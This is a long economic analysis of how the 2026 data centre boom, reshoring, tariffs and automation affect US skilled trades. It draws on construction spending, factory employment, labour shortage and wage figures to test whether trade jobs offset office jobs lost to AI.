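Grid work is probably steadier than data centre work. Storms bring down lines and transformers wear out whatever happens to AI, and a new transmission line serves houses and factories as well as data centres. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies that electricity demand would still rise by 1.5 percent a year if data centres stopped growing. Over the previous two decades it grew by less than 0.5 percent a year on average, according to an earlier Goldman report.

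Power plants have a worse employment record. While demand for electricity was flat and plants became more efficient, employment at American power plants fell from 197,500 in January 2000 to 140,700 in December 2020. It has recovered only part of that loss. Solar construction depends on subsidies that a later Congress can remove.

Power construction is also more closely tied to data centres than it used to be. Excluding data centres and the power to supply them, American nonresidential construction spending fell by 7.9 percent in the year to June 2026, according to KPMG. The same contractors often do both kinds of work. An executive at ArchKey Solutions, an electrical contractor with about 5,000 employees, told the trade magazine Electrical Contractor that data centre growth had led the company to renew its emphasis on power generation. If AI companies cut their spending, electricians could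 lose work on data centres and nearby gas plants at the same time. Line workers would have more other work available, but there are only about 130,000 of them.

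## Reshoring, factory building and factory jobs

Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build factories, and machinists, maintenance technicians and some electricians then work in them. People who expect the trades to offset office jobs lost to AI often treat both kinds of work as benefits of reshoring, the return of manufacturing from abroad. But in 2026 American companies spent much less on building factories than they had a year or two earlier, while official figures showed factory employment rising after a long decline.

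### A building boom that peaked in 2024

Two laws signed in August 2022 supported the boom in factory building. The CHIPS and Science Act subsidised semiconductor plants, and the Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for clean energy, including factories that make batteries and solar panels. Private spending on factory construction rose from an annual rate of $79 billion in June 2021 to $236 billion in June 2024, according to the Boston Fed's *Manufacturing Gains from Green Energy and Semiconductor Spending*.

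Part of that rise came before the laws passed. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) studied local employment in the chip industry by comparing counties that had chipmakers with counties that had other high-tech employers but no chipmakers. Hiring appeared to respond as early as spring 2021, when the Senate took up a forerunner of the CHIPS Act, so a comparison that starts in August 2022 would miss some of the law's effect.

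The boom was also concentrated in a few industries. Plants for computers, electronics and electrical goods accounted for 72 percent of the growth between August 2021 and August 2024, according to the data graphics site Voronoi. Spending on these plants rose more than elevenfold, compared with 64 percent for all other factories.

The table adjusts for inflation. *America's Manufacturing Recovery Is Uneven as Factory Construction Falls* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports the growth rates, which come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The last column compounds these rates.

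| Year | Real change in investment in factory buildings | Level, with 2021 as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +24.2% | 124 |
| 2023 | +51.7% | 188 |
| 2024 | +20.8% | 228 |
| 2025 | −13.2% | 198 |

Even after the fall in 2025, companies were building about twice as much factory space as in 2021. The decline continued in 2026, and in September spending was at an annual rate of $167.2 billion, down 17.9 percent from $203.7 billion a year earlier. Spending had fallen only slightly since July, according to FRED's *Total Private Construction Spending*, but Obando (2026) reported in *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* that it dropped again in October.

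The size of the total drop is less certain, because in May 2026 the Census Bureau revised its figures going back to 2019, according to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure*. The 2024 figures above predate that revision. Duprey (2026), in *Trump Said He'd Rebuild America's Factories*, puts the drop at roughly 32 percent. The headline measures it from President Biden's departure in January 2025, but the article measures it from the 2024 peak.

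Duprey gives three reasons for the decline: the big chip plants are nearly finished and no comparable wave has followed, companies have cancelled battery and clean energy plants as subsidies came under political attack, and tariffs have made steel and imported equipment more expensive. The spending data fit the first two. Spending on electronics plants led the decline at the end of 2025, falling 5.5 percent in December alone, according to KPMG's *Slight blip up in construction* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Factory Construction Falls as Clean-Tech Capacity Keeps Growing* (2026) reports that investment in clean technology factories fell to $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since early 2023, and that newly announced projects dropped from $11 billion to about $2 billion in a single quarter.

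### Where the factory builders went

Nobody publishes a count of tradespeople who lost factory-building work, but data centres provide a rough guide. They cost about $10 million per megawatt to build and take 5 to 8 worker-years of labour, or 0.5 to 0.8 worker-years per $1 million. By that measure, the $36.5 billion drop in factory construction spending in the year to September 2026 removed 18,000 to 29,000 full-time jobs. The true number may be higher, because electrical equipment takes up an unusually large share of a data centre's budget, leaving less for labour.

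Goldman estimated that data centres added about 9,000 construction jobs a month, so the decline in factory building cancelled out two to three months of those gains. Measured from the 2024 peak, the decline is about twice as large.

Data centre builders could hire crews from chip plants that were nearing completion, because both kinds of project need electricians and pipefitters with much the same skills. A pipefitter who moves from a chip plant to a data centre stays employed, which is a benefit of the AI boom, but the new job replaces a lost construction job and does not offset a lost office job.

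In November 2026 the White House claimed that the country had gained nearly 112,000 factory construction jobs since President Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *White House Says U.S. Manufacturing Added 72,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the fall in spending. The whole construction industry gained only 93,000 jobs in the year to November, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). The White House figure probably includes workers at industrial building firms who were building other things, such as data centres.

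### Factory jobs fell, then recovered

Factory employment reached about 12.9 million in early 2023, then drifted down while spending on factory construction was still climbing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a loss of 87,000 factory jobs for 2024. Factories lost another 68,000 jobs in 2025, and December was the eighth monthly loss in a row, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing Job Losses Continue Despite Modest Nonfarm December Employment Gain*.

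Manufacturing employment began to recover in 2026. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, bringing the gain since the December 2025 low to 117,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That gain recovers about three-quarters of the losses first reported for the previous two years and brings total manufacturing employment to 12.7 million.

This appears to be better evidence for the offset than anything in construction. A gain of 117,000 in eleven months is about 10,600 a month, almost exactly Goldman's estimate of how many office jobs AI was removing each month.

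The gain may be smaller than that. Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, points out that factory employment in ADP's payroll data was almost flat over the same months. Official figures also show very little recovery among production workers. If the official figures are right, most of the new factory jobs went to managers, engineers, sales staff and clerks, some of whom do work that AI may replace. Duprey, however, reports that in a July survey of purchasing managers, factory employment expanded for the first time in 33 months. But that survey measures how many firms are growing, without weighting them by how many people they hired.

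### How much of the gain comes from AI

Wolf Street credits the recovery to orders for AI infrastructure. The official data can't confirm this directly because the payroll survey classifies factories by what they make, not by who buys it. For example, it counts a pump factory as machinery whether the pumps are for cooling servers or draining mines.

Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components added 3,000 of November's 13,000 jobs, and machinery and primary metals added 2,000 each. Roughly, AI accounts for a little under a quarter of the gain if it explains only the electronics jobs, and just over half if it explains all three groups. The higher figure is generous, since tariffs protect metal producers and many of their customers have nothing to do with AI.

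Production data point towards the lower end. Manufacturing output rose 2.2 percent in the year to October, according to the Federal Reserve figures that Bureaucracy Times cites. Without computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, it rose 1.8 percent, so these industries supplied only about a fifth of the growth even though chip output rose 15.3 percent. Cars and car parts contributed more, with output up 9.5 percent. Production of electrical equipment and appliances, which include transformers and switchgear, fell 2.4 percent in October.

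If AI accounts for between a fifth and a half of the 117,000 jobs, it created roughly 23,000 to 59,000 factory jobs in eleven months, or 2,000 to 5,000 a month. That would be a useful addition to the construction jobs, but many of the factory jobs are outside the skilled trades.

### How tariffs add and remove factory jobs

The other common explanation for the recovery is tariffs, which are taxes on imports. A 25 percent tariff on foreign steel, for example, makes imported steel more expensive, so American mills can charge more and sell more, and they hire more workers. Economists call this import protection, and it is what supporters of tariffs have in mind.

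But many other factories buy steel, and tariffs raise their costs. By June 2026 tariffs had helped push up the price of steel by 17 percent, copper by 26 percent and aluminium by 52 percent over the year, according to KPMG. If steel makes up a tenth of an appliance maker's costs, a 17 percent increase raises its total costs by 1.7 percent. If the company raises its prices by the same 1.7 percent and sales fall by twice that percentage, it sells 3.4 percent fewer appliances and needs proportionally fewer workers. Far more Americans work in factories that use steel than in mills that make it, so small job losses at many factories can outweigh a large gain at the mills.

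Foreign governments may retaliate with tariffs on American exports, which reduces employment at exporters. A factory takes years to pay for itself, so a company that doesn't know next year's tariff on its parts also has reason to delay building one. In 2026 the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico was subject to annual reviews, which made it harder to plan a factory that depends on either country.

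Federal Reserve economists Flaaen and Pierce (2019) measured the first three effects for the 2018 tariffs in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs on a Globally Connected U.S. Manufacturing Sector*. They scored each industry on how much of its output the tariffs protected, how much the tariffs raised its costs and how exposed its exports were to retaliation. They then compared employment in industries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

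| Effect of the 2018 tariffs | Difference in employment |
|---|---|
| Import protection | +0.3% |
| Dearer inputs | −1.1% |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.7% |
| Combined, before rounding | −1.4% |

The method compares industries with each other, so it would miss a slowdown that affected every industry equally and can't show what happened to manufacturing as a whole. Russ and Cox (2020), in *Steel Tariffs and U.S. Jobs Revisited*, used the finding on input costs to estimate that the steel and aluminium tariffs alone left the country with about 75,000 fewer factory jobs.

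*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024) compared places instead of industries. It found that import tariffs had no significant effect on employment in the areas where protected industries were concentrated, while retaliatory tariffs by other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming. The two studies differ on how much harm higher input prices did, but neither found the large gain in factory jobs that the tariffs were meant to produce.

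Tariffs can bring a particular factory to a country. After the United States taxed imported washing machines in 2018, Samsung and LG made more of them in new American plants. In *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020) estimated that the tariff created about 1,800 jobs and cost consumers about $1.5 billion a year, or more than $800,000 a year for each job.

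In its *State of U.S. Tariffs* series, the Budget Lab at Yale modeled the much broader tariffs of 2025. That summer, it forecast that they would make manufacturing output about 2 percent larger in the long run and construction output more than 3 percent smaller. If employment changed in proportion, factories would gain about 250,000 jobs and construction would lose at least as many. Tariff rates have changed several times since, so the numbers are out of date, but a shift from construction to manufacturing would matter for the trades because construction firms employ far more electricians and plumbers than factories do.

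The actual figures since 2025 don't settle the question. Factory employment fell for eight months after the tariffs of April 2025, but it was already falling before then. It rose in 2026, when AI orders were growing and tariffs were still in force. The November figures by industry are also mixed. Primary metals gained 2,000 jobs, while furniture, which became subject to its own tariffs in October 2025, lost 3,000.

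AI companies have also avoided some of the cost of tariffs, because many imported parts for data centres received waivers, according to KPMG. The waivers keep data centres cheaper to build, which helps the electricians who wire them, but also give companies less reason to buy the equipment from American factories.

### Why new plants need fewer people

A company that moves production to the United States usually automates more of the work than it did abroad, because American workers cost more. Suppose a machine costs $120,000 a year to own and run and does the work of two people. If each worker costs $15,000 a year, the machine saves only $30,000 in labor costs, so the company wouldn't buy it. At $70,000 per worker, it saves $140,000 and is worth buying. High American wages make reshored jobs attractive, but they also reduce the number of jobs that reshoring creates.

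A new plant also usually needs fewer people than an older American one. The owner of an old factory has already paid for its machines and may keep them running for decades, even if they need many operators. Automating them one at a time means stopping production and fitting robots into a layout designed for people. A company that starts with an empty site can plan the whole line around the latest equipment.

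National factory output grew by 2.2 percent in the year to October 2026, while factory employment grew by about 0.8 percent in the year to November. Manufacturers were also using only 76 percent of their capacity, below the long-run average of 78.2 percent, so many could produce more without building new factories.

Automation changes who works in a factory as well as how many. For example, an old line might have 100 operators and 5 maintenance workers, while a new line with the same output might need 30 operators and 10 maintenance workers. Total employment would fall from 105 to 40, but maintenance jobs would double. Maintenance technicians find out why a machine has stopped and replace its motors, bearings and sensors. Electricians look after the power supply and the controls, and machinists cut metal parts to precise dimensions, often on computer-controlled tools. Chip plants also need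 pipefitters for the lines that carry very pure water and hazardous gases.

Factory jobs are good jobs for tradespeople. The median electrician earns about $11,000 more in manufacturing than in the trade as a whole, and the work stays in one place. But only about 49,000 electricians, or 6 percent of the trade, work in manufacturing, where they make up 0.4 percent of the workforce. If the 117,000 factory jobs added in 2026 had the same mix, fewer than 500 of them were for electricians.

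There are more machinists, machinery mechanics and welders, but even with them included, skilled trades probably make up less than a tenth of factory employment. That would mean fewer than 12,000 of the new jobs, or about one month of office losses at Goldman's rate. The figure could be somewhat larger because new plants employ a higher share of maintenance workers than old ones, but not if Chinn is right that production workers have largely been left out of the recovery.

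### The chip plants in Arizona

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building the best-known reshoring project, a group of chip plants in Phoenix. TSMC promised more in its announcements as its plans grew.

| Announcement | Planned investment | Plants | Direct jobs promised | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1 | more than 1,600 | $7.5 million |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 | 4,500 | $8.9 million |
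| April 2024 | more than $65 billion | 3 | about 6,000 | $10.8 million |

TSMC's record on promised jobs in Arizona is good by the standards of industrial announcements. When it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion in March 2025, it employed just over 3,000 people in the state. That was nearly twice its original promise and half of the 6,000 jobs promised for three plants, even though only the first plant was producing chips.

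The totals overstate how quickly the jobs reached Americans. In August 2024, *The New York Times* reported that about half of TSMC's roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. The company had also postponed its first production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install specialised equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan over the objections of local building unions. EconoTimes reports that the first plant still began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024.

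The US Commerce Department also expected the three plants to create more than 20,000 "accumulated unique construction jobs". Anyone who works on the site counts as one job, however briefly they work there, so the figure can't be compared with the 6,000 permanent jobs.

Chip plants create more permanent jobs per dollar invested than data centres do. Meta expects about 1,000 permanent jobs from its investment of more than $50 billion in Louisiana, or about one for every $50 million. In its 2024 plan, TSMC promised nearly five times as many per dollar. But many chip plant jobs are for engineers and for technicians who run the chipmaking equipment, and only some are in the skilled trades.

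### Announced jobs and payrolls

Headline counts of reshored jobs are totals of company promises like TSMC's. The best known comes from the Reshoring Initiative, which campaigns for companies to move production to the United States. It counted about 244,000 jobs that companies announced in 2024 through reshoring and foreign investment. Factory employment fell by 87,000 that year.

Both figures can be correct. Jobs announced in 2024 may not be filled until 2027, so they wouldn't yet appear on any payroll. The tally also counts only new jobs, while payrolls reflect closures, layoffs and automation at existing factories. In a workforce of 12.7 million, a loss of 2 percent of existing jobs would cancel out 254,000 new ones. The payroll figure is the relevant one for judging whether factory jobs can offset lost office jobs, because laid-off office workers have to compete with laid-off factory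 workers for the same openings.

Delays and cancellations account for some of the rest. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded directly to chip projects, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by EconoTimes. The department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones. Nine were overdue and 125 were still in progress, so most of the unpaid money is for unfinished work, not failed projects.

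The number of operating American clean technology factories, which make solar, wind, battery and electric vehicle products, rose from 305 in early 2025 to 418 in the third quarter of 2026, while announcements of new ones nearly stopped. These factories may keep hiring as they increase production, but the electricians and pipefitters who would have built the next ones will need other projects.

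## Shortages and pay in the building trades

Electricians and pipefitters who finish work on a factory should find other projects easily if construction is short of workers, as contractors insist. Economists say there is a labour shortage when employers want to hire more people at the going wage than are available. If a homeowner offers half the local rate and no electrician replies, that isn't evidence of a shortage.

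Most shortages end on their own as employers who can't fill posts raise pay, which attracts some workers and leads some customers to wait. This is slow in the skilled trades because training takes years. In the meantime, a shortage should produce many unfilled posts, few unemployed workers, longer hours for those in work, and pay that rises faster than elsewhere. Any one of these can have another cause, so the evidence is convincing only where several appear together.

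### Open jobs and unemployed workers

American construction firms had 259,000 open jobs at the end of October 2026, according to *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026). Those openings made up 3 percent of all construction jobs, filled and unfilled. Openings were up 32 percent from a year earlier but down 16.5 percent from September.

Those percentages imply about 310,000 open jobs in September 2026 and 196,000 in October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 275,000 in November 2025, though that figure may not be seasonally adjusted. Much of the 32 percent rise therefore reflects an unusually low starting point.

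Comparing open jobs with hires gives a rough idea of how long jobs stay open. From November 2025 to January 2026, construction employers had an average of 253,000 open jobs at the end of each month and hired an average of 262,000 people a month. At that pace, they would fill all their open jobs in about a month. The real wait is longer because some hires never involve an advertised job, but most openings don't appear to go unfilled.

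Vacancy figures can also miss a shortage. A contractor that turns down a project because it has no crew may never advertise the jobs. And a month's average for all of construction can hide posts for experienced electricians that stay open for half a year.

Unemployment in construction was low in September, at 3.5 percent, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). In October it was 3.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Early autumn is a good time for building and cold weather stops work on many sites, so the fair comparison is with the same month in earlier years. The table uses government figures that the association compiled in *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings,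 and Unemployment, 2024-2026* (2026) and two earlier editions.

| Construction unemployment rate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| May | 3.9% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| June | 3.3% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| July | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| August | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Two years of rapid data centre building hardly changed the unemployment rate in construction, which was, if anything, a little higher in the spring and early summer of 2026 than a year before. The number of unemployed construction workers fell from 347,000 in August 2025 to 309,000 in August 2026. Since the rate barely moved, the number of people who work in construction or last worked there must have fallen too. Some may have left the industry or the country, and new population estimates that the government adopted in January may account for part of the drop.

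At October's higher unemployment rate, the same pool would include about 360,000 unemployed construction workers, or roughly ten for every seven open jobs. Particular skills could still be in short supply, since neither figure separates electricians from carpenters.

Working hours are more suggestive of a shortage. The average working week in construction lengthened from 38.9 hours in October 2025 to 39.4 a year later, while across the private sector it rose from 34.2 to 34.4. These averages come from dividing weekly pay by hourly pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hourly and weekly earnings of all employees on private nonfarm payrolls*. Across construction's 8.4 million workers, the extra half hour a week equals the work of about 107,000 more people, nearly as many as the 124,000 jobs the industry added over the same year. Employers often lengthen hours first when they find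 it hard to recruit, but they also do so when they doubt that the work will last.

### How a trade association gets to 349,000

Associated Builders and Contractors explains its much-quoted estimate of 349,000 net new workers in *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). It starts with forecasts of inflation-adjusted construction spending and assumes that each additional $1 billion requires about 3,450 workers. The model then accounts for current job openings, unemployment in the industry and expected retirements, though the association doesn't publish how much each contributes.

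The association's chief economist, Anirban Basu, said that retirements would account for most of the demand in 2026. Fewer than half of the 349,000 "net new workers" would therefore fill additional jobs rather than replace people who leave.

In January 2025 the association forecast a need for 439,000 workers in 2025 and 499,000 in 2026, when it expected spending to pick up "in response to presumed lower interest rates", according to FloorDaily's *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers in 2025* (2025). By January 2026 forecasters expected very little growth in spending, so the association cut its 2026 forecast by 150,000. It had also lowered its conversion rate from the 3,550 jobs per $1 billion reported in Contractor Supply Magazine's *Construction Industry Must Attract 439,000 Workers in 2025* (2025), but that 3 percent cut was small compared with the 30 percent drop in the forecast.

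The association now says the need will rise to 456,000 in 2027 because it expects spending to start growing again. It made much the same prediction about 2026, but the recovery didn't come. Construction spending in July 2026 was 3.8 percent lower than a year earlier, according to KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026). KPMG also expected two interest rate increases by the end of the year.

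Construction employment rose while spending fell, which raises doubts about the model. Spending fell by 3.8 percent, or about $85 billion. At 3,450 jobs per $1 billion, the industry should have lost more than 290,000 jobs, and the predicted loss would be larger after adjusting for inflation. Instead, it gained 124,000 jobs in the year to October, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. Crews often stay on while spending falls, so a lag may explain part of the difference.

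The conversion rate of 3,450 jobs per $1 billion is also too high for data centres. It is close to the average for all construction, where 8.4 million people carry out about $2.2 trillion of work a year. Estimates from CSIS and Abilene suggest that a data centre takes only about 500 to 800 worker-years per $1 billion. KPMG puts data centre construction at an annual rate of $75.2 billion in July, up about $27 billion (57 percent) from a year earlier. That increase amounts to about 94,000 jobs at the conversion rate, but only 14,000 to 22,000 at the data centre rates. KPMG thinks official data probably understate the AI boom, so the true increase in work may be larger, but the conversion rate would still overstate the number of jobs.

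The association's figure of 349,000 is a forecast of recruitment over a year, whereas vacancies are counted on a single day. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, nevertheless wrote that there were "almost 350,000 openings in 2026" in a passage about electricians, plumbers and cooling technicians, but the figure covers every construction occupation, including labourers, estimators and bookkeepers. Construction firms hired about 380,000 people in January 2026 alone, many of them from other construction firms.

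Britain's Construction Industry Training Board forecast in 2025 that the country's construction industry would need 239,300 extra workers over five years, or about 48,000 a year. This too is a forecast of recruitment, and much of the demand comes from housing and infrastructure, so it is weak evidence of how AI has affected British trades.

### What employers report

Employer surveys give the gloomiest picture. In a September 2026 survey by the National Association of Home Builders, an average of 47 percent of members reported shortages across nine construction trades, up from 42 percent in April 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). The association says this share is higher than at any time in the housing boom of 2004 to 2006. In Georgia, a survey that Hansen reported in September found that data centres were increasing competition for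 skilled workers and affecting other developments.

Survey answers about shortages depend on what each firm means by the word. A builder who can't find a plumber at last year's rate will report a shortage, even if plumbers are available for 10 percent more. The surveys also count firms rather than vacancies, so a builder looking for one tiler counts as much as a contractor looking for two hundred electricians. Members also know how their association uses the results. Associated Builders and Contractors, for example, used its forecast to call for a new work visa and promote its own training programmes.

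The bias is probably similar from one survey to the next, so the rise from 42 to 47 percent is more informative than either number. It is still odd that American builders report more shortages now than during the boom of the 2000s, when they were building more homes. They started only about 1.36 million homes in 2025, a quarter fewer than the 1.8 million or more they started each year during the boom.

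Homebuilders may report a shortage of workers because retirement, immigration enforcement or competition from data centres has left fewer people available to build houses. Another possible reason is that builders face high costs and customers who can't pay more, so they can't match what other employers offer. In that case, the shortage partly reflects what builders can afford to pay.

Contractors outside housing are pessimistic too, which Obando (2026) attributes to high construction costs and slow demand outside the data center boom in *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work*. An industry with a general shortage of workers would normally have more customers than it could serve.

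### Pay in construction and in offices

Pay is the most useful test of a shortage because employers can report a shortage at no cost but must spend money to raise pay. In September 2026, hourly pay in construction was 4.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Associated General Contractors of America. Preliminary October figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show a larger rise.

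| Industry | Hourly pay, October 2026 | Change in a year | Weekly pay, October 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $42.03 | +4.7% | $1,656 | +6.1% |
| Utilities | $56.33 | +5.9% | $2,428 | +7.6% |
| Manufacturing | $37.24 | +3.8% | $1,508 | +5.1% |
| Information | $55.70 | +4.6% | $2,061 | +3.7% |
| Financial activities | $49.74 | +3.2% | $1,865 | +3.2% |
| Professional and business services | $46.25 | +3.0% | $1,702 | +3.6% |
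| All private industries | $38.00 | +3.1% | $1,307 | +3.7% |

Construction passes the test by a modest margin, with hourly pay growing 1.6 percentage points faster than the private-sector average. October may have been an unusually good month, since FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Construction* (2026) shows yearly growth of 4.2 to 4.4 percent in every month from May to September. Utilities, which employ many line workers, raised pay faster than construction did.

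The increase was larger at specialty trade contractors, which employ most electricians and plumbers. Their workers' hourly pay rose 5.5 percent in the year to January 2026, to $38.05, after rising 3.9 percent the year before, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Employment, Average Hourly Earnings, and Unemployment* (2026). This faster growth is some of the best national evidence that tradespeople became harder to hire.

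The table also helps show whether trade jobs can match the pay of lost office jobs. In October 2025 average weekly pay in construction was 5 percent lower than in professional and business services, which include law, consulting and software firms. A year later the gap was less than 3 percent. But construction workers worked more hours, and their hourly pay was still 9 percent lower. Professional and business services also include cleaners, security guards and temporary staff, who lower the average, so the gap between construction workers and office staff is wider.

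Changes in average pay can be misleading. In the information industry, average hourly pay rose almost as fast as in construction while the industry was losing thousands of jobs a month. If a firm stops hiring junior staff at $35 an hour and keeps its senior staff at $70, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise.

### KPMG's comparison of states and contractors

National averages can hide a shortage that is limited to a few states, so economists at KPMG looked at the 12 states with the most data centre construction. Osmonbekov reports that weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in those states rose by nearly 7 percent a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4 percent for all industries nationwide. A worker who started on $60,000 would earn about $68,700 after two years at the faster rate and $64,900 at the slower one.

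The groups being compared differ in both state and occupation. Trade pay has been rising faster than other pay nationwide, so some of the 3-point gap would exist without data centres. The increases of 3.9 and 5.5 percent at specialty trade contractors nationwide average 4.7 percent a year. Trade pay in the 12 states rose a little over 2 points a year faster than that, and part of this difference may come from longer hours.

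KPMG also compared pay within a single trade. In the first quarter of 2026, pay at nonresidential electrical contractors was 6.7 percent higher than a year earlier, while pay at residential electrical contractors was up only 2.6 percent. KPMG found that the gap, measured by yearly averages, was the widest since at least 2000. Electricians need the same basic training for either kind of firm, so a national shortage should have raised pay quickly at both, but pay rose quickly only at the nonresidential firms, which work on the large projects. The county studies could easily have missed this difference because they averaged pay across all occupations.

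Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, used a different control, comparing pay in commercial building, which includes data centres, with pay in industrial building in the same states. *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce* (Once, 2026) reports that commercial pay had risen 8.8 percent relative to industrial pay since late 2021 in the ten states with the heaviest data centre spending, and 3.6 percent elsewhere. The difference is about 1 percentage point a year. Oxford called it "suggestive rather than statistically conclusive".

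Together these comparisons suggest that data centres have raised annual pay growth in the trades by perhaps 1 or 2 percentage points in the busiest states. For someone on $60,000, that is an extra $600 to $1,200 each year.

### Inflation, overtime and the mix of jobs

Hourly pay in construction rose 4.7 percent over the year, but prices rose by about 3.7 percent, so the real gain was about 1 percent.

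The gain is just as modest over a longer period. YCharts' *US Construction, Specialty Trade Contractors Real Average Hourly Earnings* (2026), which uses inflation-adjusted government data, shows pay rising 2.5 percent, from $11.71 an hour in October 2021 to $12.00 in November 2025, in early-1980s dollars. Pay fell sharply behind prices in 2022, and much of the growth since then has made up for that loss. The gain was about the same for construction as a whole.

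Overtime premiums inflate the hourly figures further, since these include them and the median wages for each trade do not. Suppose an electrician earns $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, then works ten more hours at time and a half. Weekly pay rises from $1,600 to $2,200, and average hourly pay in the statistics rises 10 percent, from $40 to $44, though the electrician's basic rate hasn't changed.

In practice, the effect on the national average is smaller. If the whole extra half hour in construction's average week was overtime at time and a half, it accounted for about 0.6 points of the 4.7 percent rise in average pay. Nonresidential firms' share of trade contractors' jobs also grew, from 54.6 to 55.8 percent in the year to October, which raised average pay by about 0.2 percent if those firms pay a fifth more than residential ones. After these adjustments, pay for the same hour of the same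 work rose by roughly 3.9 percent, barely more than prices.

KPMG's figures for electrical contractors are more sensitive to hours. Its state comparison uses weekly pay, and if its comparison of contractors does too, a small difference in overtime could explain nearly all of the 4.1-point gap between nonresidential and residential contractors. One extra hour at time and a half adds 3.75 percent to the weekly pay of someone who works 40 hours. Electricians at data centres would still be earning more, and the extra hours would still be a sign of strong demand, but their hourly rate would have risen much less than the headline figure suggests.

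Overtime also explains how some workers earn very high pay. IRMI reports that it isn't uncommon for skilled technicians working on data centres to receive more than $200,000 a year, including signing bonuses. That is over three times the median for electricians. At Virginia's rate of about $56 an hour for a fully trained electrician, a 40-hour week for 50 weeks pays $112,000. With overtime at time and a half, a 60-hour week pays $196,000, and a bonus of a few thousand dollars would bring the total above $200,000. At that overtime rate, working about 67 hours a week doubles the pay for a 40-hour week. Reports of doubled pay can therefore be accurate even if the base hourly rate hasn't doubled.

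Ken Simonson of the Associated General Contractors of America told Osmonbekov that data centre developers are willing to pay overtime and cover travel, meals and housing for workers from other parts of the country. *‘It’s about taking care of people’* (Obando, 2026) describes contractors attracting workers with benefits on and off the site. Wage statistics often exclude such payments, so they may understate how much developers spend to get crews. Simonson said developers regard labour costs as minor compared with what they expect to earn by opening sooner. They will therefore pay what it takes to get the workers they need this month, but have little reason to raise pay for the whole trade.

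### Homebuilding loses workers

Electricians and plumbers can move from housing to data centre work, and judging by the employment figures, many seem to have done so. The table separates residential and nonresidential trade contractors. The job levels come from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the changes in jobs and pay come from Osmonbekov.

| | Residential | Nonresidential |
|---|---|---|
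| Trade contractors' jobs, October 2026 | 2.33 million | 2.95 million |
| Change in the year to November 2026 | −27,800 | +80,600 |
| Rise in electrical contractors' pay, year to early 2026 | 2.6% | 6.7% |

Trade contractors overall gained 52,800 jobs over 12 months, or 4,400 a month. That is less than half of the 9,000 a month that Goldman attributed to data centres in the spring, and two-fifths of the number of office jobs it estimated AI was removing each month. These figures are volatile. In the year to October, residential firms had lost 35,800 jobs and nonresidential firms had gained about 101,000.

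Residential firms lost 27,800 jobs. Even if each loss was a worker moving to a nonresidential firm, those moves would account for only about a third of the jobs that nonresidential firms added. The rest would have gone to apprentices, unemployed workers and people from other industries. But residential firms could have grown if nonresidential firms had not hired so many people, so the fall in residential employment may understate the effect of that hiring.

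Oxford Economics estimated that larger effect by comparing states. In the typical state with heavy data centre activity, nonresidential construction employment had outgrown residential by 13.2 percent since late 2021, compared with 3.5 percent in other states. Among trade contractors, the gaps were 17.7 percent and 4.6 percent. Once reports that up to 45,000 more people would have been building homes if the ten states with heavy data centre activity had followed the pattern elsewhere.

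The 45,000 is about 14 percent of the 319,000 construction jobs that Goldman linked to data centres over roughly the same period. If both estimates are right, that share of the jobs displaced work in homebuilding, and the net gain was nearer 274,000. The 45,000 is an upper estimate because some of the difference may reflect a local slump in demand for new homes. The ten states include Texas, Arizona and Georgia, which have large housing markets with cycles of their own.

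### Pulled away or laid off

Simonson doubts that data centres alone explain the slump in homebuilding, and mostly blames high mortgage rates and house prices. Higher mortgage rates raise the monthly cost of a house, so fewer people can buy one and builders start fewer homes. Electricians who wire homes then have less to do, and would need other work even if no data centres were being built.

Plenty of evidence supports this explanation. Spending on private residential construction fell 7.3 percent in the year to July, according to KPMG, and 63 percent of builders were offering incentives to buyers. An index of builders' confidence dropped to 25 in November, its lowest since 2012. If homebuilders were mainly losing workers they wanted to keep, they would probably be raising pay, but residential electrical contractors raised pay by less than the average employer.

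Competition from data centres is still part of the explanation. Richard Osika, a developer and contractor, told Osmonbekov that a large data centre nearby can leave homebuilders without the crews they were counting on. This can happen in one town while builders in another lay people off. Data centres may also be hurting homebuilders through mortgage rates as well as wages. KPMG expects long-term interest rates to stay high and notes that public and private borrowing is growing. AI companies are among the large borrowers.

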